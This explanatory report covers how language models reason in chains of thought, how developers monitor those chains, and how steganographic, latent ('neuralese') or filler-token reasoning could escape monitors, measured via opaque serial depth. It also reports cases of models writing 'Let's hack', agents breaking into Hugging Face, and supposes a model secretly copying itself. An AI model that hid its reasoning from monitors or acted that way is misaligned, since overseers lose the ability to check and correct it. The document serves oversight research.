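# Unreadable Chain of Thought: How Steganographic and Latent Reasoning Let AI Models Compute Longer Than People Can Follow

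## How a language model computes and writes down its reasoning

Unreadable chain of thought is reasoning that a language model does in a form people cannot follow. It can be text that makes no sense to them, ordinary-looking text with a hidden second meaning, or numbers that never become text. A model that reasoned this way could compute for a long time and report in English only occasionally. Today's models still rely heavily on writing because they compute in short bursts and need the text they write to carry results from one burst to the next.

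### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers, called an activation vector, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta that researchers often study, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer adds to the vector at every token's position. The vector for "bank" starts out the same in every sentence, but in later layers it depends on whether the earlier words were about rivers or money.

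Nearly all large models are transformers, whose layers have two parts. As Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the multi-layer perceptron processes information within each position, and attention moves information between positions. At every position, attention computes three vectors from the activation there, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the match scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. The layer then uses this average to update the position's activation. Later tokens never influence earlier ones, so the keys and values of old text stay fixed, and the software stores them instead of recomputing them for every new token.

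A forward pass is one run through all the layers. At the end of the pass, the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and starts the next pass.

### A small sum in one pass and in written steps

*All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama models on sums of the form 23 − 20 + 6, with numbers up to 100. The models had to give the answer straight after the equals sign, in a single pass. Llama-3-8B got 30% right, and its successor Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size, got 98%.

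To find which layers do the arithmetic, researchers disabled parts of Llama-3.1-8B until its answers became wrong. In roughly the first half of the layers, they replaced the vector at each position with an average over many sums that have the same token there, which removed any information about the other numbers. They then let the last position read from the others for only two layers. The model still solved 97% of the sums of this form that it could solve when intact. It can therefore keep 23, 20 and 6 at their own positions for half the layers, transfer them to the last position over the next two, and do the arithmetic there. It doesn't need to compute 23 − 20 earlier and store the 3.

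In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) followed the addition of two numbers through the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct using probes, simple classifiers that read one fact off the activations at one layer. Probes for the total did hardly better than chance in the first eight layers, improved sharply around layer 16 and were almost always right from layer 19 on. Probes for the carried digits became accurate at about the same depth. When Yan decoded each layer's vector as though it were the final one, the correct token first ranked highest somewhere between layers 23 and 31. Probes can show that a fact is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Still, these results fit Mamidanna and colleagues' finding, from disabling layers, that the total is present in the activations for some layers before it becomes a word.

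The forward pass is nearly over after the first step, but a second step can still fit if both are short. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" partly by using an internal representation of Texas. When they replaced it with the representation of California, the output changed to "Sacramento". The model doesn't have enough layers to work through hundreds of dependent steps in one pass.

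A model can get around this by writing out intermediate steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) posed the same sum as a word problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the prompt included a sample question with only its final answer. When the sample answer also showed the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3, then that 3 + 6 = 9. The paper named this method chain-of-thought prompting, and "chain of thought" (CoT) is now the general term for reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

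In the written version, the 3 starts as a pattern of activations in the upper layers of one pass. Sampling turns it into a token, which becomes input to the first layer of the next pass. The model can then use all the layers of that pass for the addition.

The stored keys and values also carry information from pass to pass, and nobody reads them. This information can move only to higher layers. What layer 10 computes at one position can reach layer 11 at a later position but never layer 5, so a line of reasoning carried this way climbs at least one layer each time it passes to a new position, and eventually reaches the last layer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that the sampled token is the only path from a late layer back to an early one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner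 and Shah, 2026) turns this into a measure, the longest chain of sequential operations between two points that people can read.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra passes help by themselves, whatever the model writes during them. When models wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, accuracy stayed about where it was with no reasoning at all. Putting the reasoning after the answer did not help either. Real written steps more than doubled the share of problems that the largest GPT and PaLM models solved on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, while accuracy on the easiest one-step problems improved little or not at all. The test shows that these models needed the content of the steps, but they dated from 2022 and had no training in using dots, so the result may not hold for every later model.

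### How long chains of thought became standard, and why they are mostly in English

At first people got chains of thought by asking models for them. Developers then began to train for them with reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. In the simplest version, the model writes a chain and an answer, and a checker scores the answer, for example by comparing it with a known result or running tests on code. Training then makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more likely, including those in the chain. This favours longer chains when more steps lead to more right answers. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, credits the written scratchpad with most of the advances in AI reasoning of the previous two years.

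An ordinary chatbot asked to think step by step writes text under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other reply. Pure outcome rewards, by contrast, depend only on the final answer. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought under such rewards to the model's activations, because training shapes both only through their contribution to that answer. They conclude that the chain may contain things that would lose reward if they appeared in the answer, such as an intent to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) makes the same point and adds that the training in effect selects for the chains most useful for getting the reward.

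That reward doesn't require English, though. The English comes from pretraining, the earlier and larger stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning then adjusts this model, so words keep roughly their usual meanings. Korbak and colleagues call this a "natural language prior". Brown-Cohen and colleagues judge that reasoning training has so far shaped the chain less than pretraining has, but warn that this may change if developers greatly scale up reasoning training.

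The evidence on that warning is mixed. In some older experiments, models trained with outcome rewards drifted away from legible English. But OpenAI found that in two of its large training runs, the chains of thought became somewhat easier to monitor early on and did not get materially worse afterwards. Two runs are limited evidence, and OpenAI acknowledged that much larger ones could turn out differently.

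### What people use the chain of thought for

The main reason to read a model's chain of thought (CoT) is to monitor it for misbehavior. A CoT monitor is an automated system, usually another language model, that reads the chain and flags anything suspicious so the developer can block the response, replace it with a safer one or have a person look at it. This can work because models often write down what they are doing when they misbehave. Korbak and colleagues give examples such as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

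A model's chain of thought can reveal an unwanted goal before the model has acted on it. It can also show that a test is broken, or that the model has recognised that it is being tested, in which case good behaviour during the test is weaker evidence of how the model behaves otherwise.

OpenAI built 13 evaluations covering 24 environments and used them to compare monitors with access to different material. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the model's chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only its actions and final outputs. Longer chains were generally easier to monitor. Monitorability was very low on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* places chain-of-thought monitoring among several layers of defence, alongside safety training, behavioural tests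 and code review.

A monitor also has to be switched on to catch anything. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI later said its CoT monitoring would likely have caught the activity if it had been running.

### Monitorability and faithfulness

People often ask whether a chain of thought is "real", which conflates two properties, faithfulness and monitorability. Faithfulness is how closely the written reasoning matches the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well an observer can infer relevant facts about the model's behaviour from what they can see. It depends on the observer as much as on the model, since a better monitor may learn more from the same text.

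Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in one pass. One path estimates that the total is about 92. A second path, running in parallel, works out that the last digit must be 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they yield 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. A model can therefore answer correctly and still give a fluent but unfaithful account, one that describes a different procedure from the one it used. Because the model gave this explanation after it had answered, the example is weak evidence about chains of thought that a model writes first and then relies on.

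Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra forward passes while the words describe something else. Or the wording may carry hidden content, which is steganography.

Evidence for faithfulness does not settle monitorability, or vice versa. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) show this in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, using a model that looks for security flaws in code. When they removed from its activations a direction associated with identifying a vulnerability, its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest, borderline evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to the answer. Yet a jury of three language models, given the code, the chain, the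 answer and the reference solution, graded the analyses correctly only 42% of the time. Giving every analysis the most common grade would have scored 53%. Two human experts agreed with each other moderately well, so the analyses were not impossible to grade.

Their second case shows the opposite. A monitor could detect when a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer, but seven different analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. A rule that used only the final answer did just as well as the monitor, which makes the result weaker than it sounds.

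Monitorability matters most directly for catching bad behaviour, and even an incomplete chain of thought can reveal a plan. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring two parts of it, legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sorts failures in a similar way. The chain can lack the relevant information, contain it in a form that others cannot easily understand, or state it clearly to a monitor that still draws the wrong conclusion. The first failure is the hardest to repair because no monitor can recover information that is missing from the text.

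When a model reasons in vectors, the vector it passes to its own next step is part of the computation. Its faithfulness is therefore hardly in question, but people can't read it.

### Neuralese and the "fragile opportunity"

Such vectors are usually called "neuralese", a name that predates the current worry about unreadable reasoning. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) suggested it in *Translating Neuralese*, where they studied pairs of artificial agents that learn to cooperate by sending each other vectors. In one of their games, two cars have to cross an intersection without being able to see each other. A message might give coordinates or just announce that a car is entering the intersection, and a person can't tell which by looking at the numbers. They tried to translate each vector by pairing it with the English phrase that would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the world.

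The word "neuralese" once referred to messages between agents but now refers to a model's private reasoning. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* quotes a passage from "AI 2027", a widely read scenario of AI development, that compares current models to a person with short-term memory loss who must constantly write thoughts down. Neuralese would let the model remember its thoughts directly. *What is neuralese?* explains that the model would still feed information from one pass into the next, but as a long stream of numbers instead of English text.

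Anca Dragan, one of the three people who coined the word, also co-wrote the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which called CoT monitoring a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Its 41 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute, and independent safety organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever were two of the paper's four endorsers. All the authors wrote as individuals, so the paper does not commit any company to anything.

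Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons why reading a model's chain of thought can help people monitor it. On hard tasks, a transformer needs the chain as working memory, so some of its reasoning has to appear there. On easier tasks, models still tend to think out loud, though this isn't guaranteed. They cautioned that the harmful part of the reasoning might be short enough to fit within a single forward pass, and they left open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning at all.

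They saw four ways to lose the opportunity:

- Much more reinforcement learning on outcomes could pull the chain away from ordinary language.
- Rewarding the chain directly, for instance for being short or inoffensive, could make it reflect the model's decisions less well.
- Pressure could leak in indirectly, because largely the same weights produce the chain and the polished answer.
- New architectures could let models do long reasoning in vectors, with no need to put any of it into words.

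They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results with each model and weigh them when deciding what to train and release. They made no recommendation on showing raw chains to users. Users might spot problems, but public exposure could also push companies to train the chain to look safe. They also did not want an unconditional promise to keep chains as they are, since some ways of supervising the reasoning itself might improve safety more than monitoring does.

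Sixteen months later, Davies and Bearman knew of no frontier model confirmed to use latent reasoning, though OpenAI had disclosed a substantial drop in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra.

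## How many steps a model can take before it must write something

A large model does billions of multiplications in one forward pass, but most of them happen at the same time. How much it can work out before it writes a token depends partly on how many operations it can do in sequence, each using the result of the one before.

### Serial and parallel work

Suppose 1,000 people each hold a number and want to know the total. They pair off and add their numbers, which leaves 500 subtotals. They then pair off the subtotals in the same way, and after ten rounds one person has the answer. Someone working alone would need 999 additions in a row. The group also does 999 additions, but it does most of them in parallel.

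Other tasks are harder to split among helpers. In one, we start with 3, square it, divide by 101 and keep the remainder, then repeat with each result. The sequence runs 3, 9, 81, 97, 16, 54. Helpers can't speed up this procedure, because nobody can square 97 until someone has found it. Shortcuts exist for a prime such as 101, but cryptographers assume that there are none for some large numbers.

Complexity theorists measure the difference with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which does one simple operation and sends the result to other gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. If every gate had its own processor, the depth would be the running time. The group's way of adding 1,000 numbers is a circuit of size 999 and depth 10.

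The circuit depth of a task is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that can perform it. It is a property of the task rather than of any one program, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues preferred it to counting a model's layers. Engineers can disagree about whether a normalisation step counts as a separate layer, but the answer doesn't change the depth of the shallowest circuit.

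### What a model can compute in a single pass

Theorists usually fix the number of layers and let the input grow. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) start from their earlier result that a transformer that answers without first writing a chain of thought can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it at any input length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. The gates can be AND, OR, NOT or majority, and each can read any number of wires. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the model have enough digits to represent a position in the text, but not many more.

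In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a tighter limit for models whose numbers have a fixed number of digits, as real models' numbers do. In one pass, such a model can solve only the problems that circuits without majority gates can solve, a smaller class called AC⁰. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s, without relying on any conjecture, that those circuits can't tell whether a long enough string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s.

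The usual test of serial reasoning in this literature is composing permutations. For example, five cups stand in a row, and each instruction in a list rearranges them. The task is to find their final order. A person would write down the new order after each instruction. A circuit can instead merge the instructions in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, until only one instruction is left. The depth this takes grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, but a transformer's depth doesn't grow at all. Nobody has found a circuit in TC⁰ that solves the problem, and most theorists believe there isn't one. If they are right, any transformer with a fixed number of layers will fail on long enough lists when it has to answer immediately.

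### What written steps add

Li, Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer that writes T tokens before its answer can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. In their construction, the model computes one gate per pass. Attention fetches the values of the gate's two inputs from the text so far, the multi-layer perceptron computes the gate's output, and the model writes that output as a token. The next pass can then build on the result with all of the model's layers available again.

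This helps only if the chain is long enough. If each written token can take one of two values, ten tokens allow only 1,024 different chains, and a wide circuit could try all of them in parallel and keep the one that is consistent with the model's own rules. For the same reason, a chain whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds almost nothing. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a chain as long as the input lets a transformer simulate any machine that reads its input once and remembers one of a fixed number of states, which is enough to solve the cups problem. A chain about as long as the square of the input's length is enough to decide whether one point in a network of one-way links can reach another. If the chain can grow as any power of the input's length, their idealised transformer solves exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial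 time. They add that running a large model for that many passes is probably impractical.

Small trained models behave as the theory predicts. When Li, Liu and colleagues trained transformers to track permutations of five objects, most models without a chain scored about 20%, the same as guessing one of five positions. Models with a chain learned the task even with few layers. To test whether the chain helped only by providing more labelled examples during training, the researchers trained other models on the same intermediate results without letting them write those results and read them back. These did worse than the models with a chain, and the gap was widest when the models had few layers.

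He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, studied what happens when a model that uses a chain of thought loses it. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit can reach on it. If an experimenter replaces the chain with something that doesn't depend on its content, such as dots or a copy of the question, accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained, because the model then answers in one more pass and a constant number of passes is still a constant-depth circuit. When the researchers erased the chain, their small transformers fell to chance on the permutation task. Models that never had a chain did well on short lists, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Adding layers increased the length at which this happened.

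The same paper tested open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and AIME. Erasing the chain lowered their scores by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences did not lower scores, but shuffling its tokens lowered them as much as erasing the chain. This is weaker evidence than the permutation results, because nobody knows the ceiling for these benchmarks. Some of the loss may come from models being unused to answering without a chain. The shuffled sentences also often included the final answer. He and colleagues point out that none of their theorems requires the chain to be faithful or readable, so a chain of private symbols would also satisfy them.

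### What is still conjecture

These theorems are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. They imply that a 60-layer model will eventually lose track of the cups, but not whether this happens after 20 instructions or 20,000. They also don't show what a model will learn, since training may never find the right weights for a task that a transformer could do in principle.

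Many of the results also depend on an unproved assumption, usually that TC⁰ is strictly smaller than some class that contains it. These include the claim about the cups and the claim that shallow circuits can't plan several moves ahead, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite as a reason to care about depth. Researchers are still far from proving such limits, as progress on circuits with only two layers shows. These circuits are made of threshold gates, which check whether a weighted sum of their inputs passes some value. For a decade, the largest number of gates that anyone had proved a specific function needs was somewhat below n², where n is the input length. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) proved a bound above n². TC⁰ circuits can be much larger and deeper, with n³ or even n¹⁰⁰ gates and any fixed number of layers.

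Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts how OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely held assumption behind many other hardness results, in October 2026. The hypothesis held that the hardest cases of a basic logic puzzle called 3-SAT take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI found an algorithm that runs slightly faster than that. The theorems about transformers use different assumptions, and the proof doesn't affect them, but it shows that decades of failed attempts to find a faster method are imperfect evidence that none exists.

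The results also depend on how theorists simplify a transformer. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists choices that change them, including numerical precision, how the model represents positions, and whether attention averages over many tokens or picks out one. When Li, Liu and colleagues rounded after every addition, as real hardware does, they could prove the TC⁰ limit only for numbers with a fixed decimal point. They left open whether it holds for floating-point numbers when precision grows with the input.

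A forward pass contains a fixed number of consecutive operations, which anyone with the model's design can count.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this count into a definition. They treat the model's whole run as one large circuit, in which the output of each pass feeds into later ones. People can read some points in this circuit, which for an ordinary chatbot are the tokens of the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer. A readable point is an interpretable bottleneck if everything carried forward has to pass through it. For each part of the circuit that computes one readable point from the others, the researchers look for the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest of these replacement circuits.

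Two rules make the count meaningful. First, a gate can only combine two numbers by an operation such as addition or multiplication, or apply a reasonably smooth function to one number. Second, the circuit's size can't grow faster than a fixed power of the number of parameters. Without the second rule, any model could be counted as shallow by replacing it with a gigantic table that lists the right output for every possible input.

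The paper's worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. The hidden neurons use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU. That makes 2 steps.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four inputs by four weights at once (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step). That makes 4.
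- The output neuron multiplies (1 step) and adds four products (2 steps). That makes 3.

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If the hidden layers had eight neurons each, two of the sums would each need one more round, making the total 11. Widening the layers therefore adds little depth, while every extra layer adds its full depth to the total.

The researchers did the same by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, at the longest input each model accepts.

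| Model | Layers | Longest input (tokens) | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | about 32,000 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | about 128,000 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | about 128,000 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | about 128,000 | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, 22 of the 26 layers use only the most recent 512 tokens and take 169 steps each. The other four use the whole input and take 181 steps each. Turning the input token into a vector and the final vector into a token adds 48 steps, for a total of 4,490 steps.

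For an ordinary transformer with L layers, vectors of D numbers and T tokens of text, the bound is O(L(log T + log D)), where O means "up to a constant factor". The logarithms appear because each layer adds up lists of about D numbers, attention also adds up a list of T numbers, and adding n numbers in parallel takes about log n steps. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the largest Gemma model's 11,662.

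### A fixed rule for what counts as readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide which points are readable, and suggested two ways to judge. The user can test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what is at that point. The user can also consider whether training rewarded the content there for imitating human text or only for being useful to the model. Both methods require judgement, and the first works only on a finished model.

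Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, wanted a number that a company could work out before training. Most of them are at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They count a point as an interpretable bottleneck if it meets these conditions:

- Pretraining first taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, which can include code or images as well as prose.
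- The model can output only tokens that got their meaning in that pretraining, apart from a few with an obvious function, such as marking the end of a text. This excludes vectors, newly invented symbols and blends of several tokens.
- Nobody has altered the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data, for example as a code for its activations.
- Training never sends gradients, the signals used to adjust weights, back through the token from later steps. Sampling normally blocks them.

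The last condition mostly follows from the others, but the paper lists it separately because gradients could push a representation away from anything a person would understand.

They also changed the gates. A gate can now compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have up to 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens, the depth comes to roughly

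L(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Four of the sums in each layer run over the width of the model: one makes the queries, keys and values, another combines the results of attention, and two are in the multi-layer perceptron. Together they give the 4⌈log₂ d⌉. Averaging the values over the text gives ⌈log₂ S⌉. The 17 includes 7 steps for comparing a query with a key of about 128 numbers, and 2 because the perceptron's inner layer is usually four times as wide as the rest of the model. The remaining 8 cover smaller operations.

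When a model with 60 layers and vectors of 8,192 (2¹³) numbers processes a text of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, each layer takes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps. The 60 layers together take 5,160 steps.

Among open-weight models with a readable chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none that can take more than 17,000 steps before it must write something. They would be surprised if a closed model could take more than twice that many. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

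Depth has also grown slowly. Among open models, it has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active in a pass, so a model with sixteen times as many active parameters is only about twice as deep. The paper combines this with trends in training compute and estimates that depth grows about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. That forecast assumes companies keep the same basic architecture and scale it as they have so far. Developers have instead added serial computation by letting models write more.

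### Ten thousand readable tokens

Suppose the 60-layer model writes a chain of 10,000 tokens. It runs 10,000 passes of up to 5,160 steps each, so the longest path through the whole computation could have more than 51 million steps, but the model's opaque serial depth is still 5,160.

The count of steps restarts from zero at each sampled token because people can read the token. A path through the stored keys and values bypasses the tokens, but it can only move to higher layers, so it ends after 60 layers. The limit of 5,160 steps is calculated for a text of 131,072 tokens, which is long enough to include the chain of thought. If the model instead passed itself vectors that people couldn't read, all 51 million steps would count.

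The number also stays the same when a model replaces part of its text with a written summary, saves notes as text or exchanges written messages with other models, because the count restarts at each of these readable points.

### Filler tokens

Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that early models gained nothing from writing dots in place of reasoning. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that this was not a basic limit of transformers. They trained a four-layer model to use such meaningless text, which they called filler tokens, on a problem called 3SUM.

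The task is to determine whether any three short strings of digits in a list add up to zero in every place, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, three do, because 10 + 73 + 27 gives 0 in both places. The model can assign one dot to each of the six possible pairs, and the six dot positions work at the same time. In one layer, each position adds up its pair. In the next, each looks for a third string that cancels its sum. The position that gives the answer then checks whether any of them found one.

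More dots therefore let the model examine more pairs, but the model processes them all in parallel, so the computation gets wider but no deeper. The text of the dots doesn't carry results forward either, since every dot is the same and the experimenter could have typed them all in advance. A transformer with any polynomial number of filler tokens remains in TC⁰, whereas a real chain of thought can take it beyond. Filler can still help with problems within TC⁰. For example, if a question asks about every combination of k items from a list of n, nᵏ dots give the model one position for each combination.

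The trained model solved 3SUM perfectly with filler dots and failed on longer lists without them, even after five times as much training. But it learned to use the dots only when its training data included written solutions that split the problem into independent pairs. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they usually do in human reasoning, didn't teach it. Pfau and colleagues took this to mean that ordinary chains of thought were unlikely to teach a model to use filler, and noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 got no benefit from filler on common benchmarks.

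Newer models do benefit somewhat from filler. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), adding fifty dots raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a large open model, from 21.1% to 24.1% on one two-step task, and filler raised it from 61% to 70% on another. The filler helped only when it came after the question, which is what we would expect if the model was using the extra positions to work on it. Opaque serial depth does not reflect these modest gains because it excludes parallel work.

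### How much the number tells us

All the published depths are upper bounds, because finding the shallowest circuit for a neural network is too hard in general. Researchers instead find a circuit that works and report its depth. For Gemma 3 1B, Google DeepMind's automatic calculator gives 5,728, and its researchers calculated 4,490 by hand. Sheffield and colleagues got 1,954 for the same model by using their more flexible gates, packing two 16-bit numbers into each 32-bit one and running normalisation alongside other steps. Depths are therefore comparable only if they were calculated by the same method. The new formula gives 5,160 for the 60-layer model and about 5,300 for Gemma 3 27B, for which a different method gives 11,662.

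Some comparisons are doubtful even within one method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated 4,096 steps for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and 11,268 for the similarly sized Gemma 3 12B. They suggest that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower, but the one they tested also had fewer layers than Gemma (28 against 48) and was measured on much less text (512 tokens against about 128,000). Per layer, the gap shrinks from nearly threefold to about 1.6 times.

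Depth also doesn't measure skill. A model with random weights has the same depth as a trained one with the same design, and Llama-3-8B has the same depth as Llama-3.1-8B but did far worse on three-number sums. Most of the 5,160 steps are rounds of addition inside large sums, so they are nothing like 5,160 thoughts. The formula gives Llama-3-8B a depth of about 2,500, yet Yan found that it needed more than half its layers to add two numbers.

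Sheffield and colleagues expect that many of the most worrying things a model might do, such as secretly starting a copy of itself inside a company, require long planning in which each step builds on the last. A shallow model would have to do some of that planning in its chain of thought. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how many steps such planning takes, so there is no known depth below which a model is safe.

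The definition can also count steps that hardly matter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers twice in every layer. Each round of rescaling adds about 100 steps, for a total of about 12,200 across 61 layers. The table holds only 16 numbers and the operation has no learned parameters, so it can't be doing any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call the resulting score a flaw in their definition. They also report that the longest path is only 25% shorter without these operations, so the flaw may not explain the whole score. They suggest that developers could justify excluding such cases one by one, or that a later version of the definition could give more weight to paths that involve more computation.

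Kimi-K3, another open model, is harder to assess. It replaces some of its attention with a mechanism that updates a running memory as it reads, which makes it deeper per layer than a standard transformer. The authors think this makes it somewhat more worrying, but less so than if it had reached the same depth with more layers.

A system with low depth can still do a large amount of unreadable computation. If many models sent each other vectors, their total computation could grow enormously while the longest path grew much less. Sheffield and colleagues therefore propose also tracking the total computation done by any group of models that communicate without readable text.

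A readable point also shows only what the model has written at that moment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a text diffusion model, which drafts a whole passage at once and then revises it. One draft might read "The answer is 8" and the next "The answer is 7". Both are clear, but a reader can't tell from them why the model changed its answer.

The most important limit of the newer definition is that it counts a chain of thought as "readable" even if reinforcement learning has turned it into nonsense or the model has learned to hide a second meaning in it. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately, because nobody can tell before training how legible a model's writing will be. A model could therefore write 10,000 tokens that no person can follow, use every one to advance its reasoning, and still have an official depth of 5,160.

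## Reasoning in text that people cannot read

How much a reader can recover from an unreadable chain of thought depends on why the text is unreadable.

- The text may be in a human language that the reader doesn't know. In one English chain, a model wrote about "相似 triangles", using the Chinese word for "similar". A translator can restore everything here.
- It may be compressed or garbled. One chain from DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, included the words "Mom likes y'all base abstracts". A reader can sometimes expand shorthand, but no translation can get meaning out of noise, and it isn't always clear which of the two the text is.
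- It may consist of invented tokens, such as C, AE, F, A, BB, D. They had no meaning before training gave them a use, so no dictionary exists. Someone would have to work out what each token does from experiments on the model.
- It may be ordinary prose that also carries a hidden message, which is steganographic reasoning. A paragraph about train times might read normally while its wording records a result from some other calculation. Translating the paragraph gives only the part about trains, and the reader doesn't know that anything is missing.

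### Chains that mix languages

Soon after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, users noticed that the reasoning it displayed sometimes switched to Chinese partway through answering an English question. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, also mixed the two languages.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, looked for the stage of training at which models begin to switch languages. They gave successive models from the Chinese company Alibaba the 500 problems of the MATH-500 benchmark in Chinese. The pretrained model switched languages on 14.8% of the problems. The chatbot version, which had also learned from written examples and human ratings, did so on 8.8%. QwQ-32B-Preview, which was trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, did so on 77.4%, with an average of seven switches per problem.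 It switched languages on only 0.6% of the English versions.

The researchers then followed another model through reinforcement learning. When the model attempted the same problem several times, the attempts that mixed languages tended to score higher, so training made mixing more common. Some switches save tokens or avoid ambiguity. For example, the English word "undefined" is a single token, while the two usual Chinese equivalents take two tokens each, and one of them can also mean "meaningless". In other cases the model used English for a technical term, or changed languages when it was stuck, though changing languages when stuck often didn't help.

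To test whether mixing languages improves reasoning, researchers blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English words when it answered Chinese questions. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, though some of that drop may come from restricting a model that had learned to reason without the restriction. But on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, the model did better when it had to stay in Chinese. Mixing languages therefore seems to be a habit that helps on average, and nothing in these results suggests that the model was trying to hide anything.

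*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mix languages more on harder tasks. Their final answers mostly stay in the language of the question, so someone who reads only the answers would miss the mixing.

Developers can train against language mixing with a language-consistency reward. *Think Natively* (2025) uses software to identify the languages in the chain and the answer, and gives a reward of 0 if both are entirely in the question's language and −1 otherwise. When DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward to R1's training, accuracy fell, but the company kept the reward. R1 still switched languages on 27.1% of the Chinese problems in Li, Xin and colleagues' test, while R1-Zero, a version trained without the reward, switched on only 10.9%. DeepSeek had reported the opposite, and the researchers suggest that the difference may come from their test setup,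 in which the model always wrote its most probable token.

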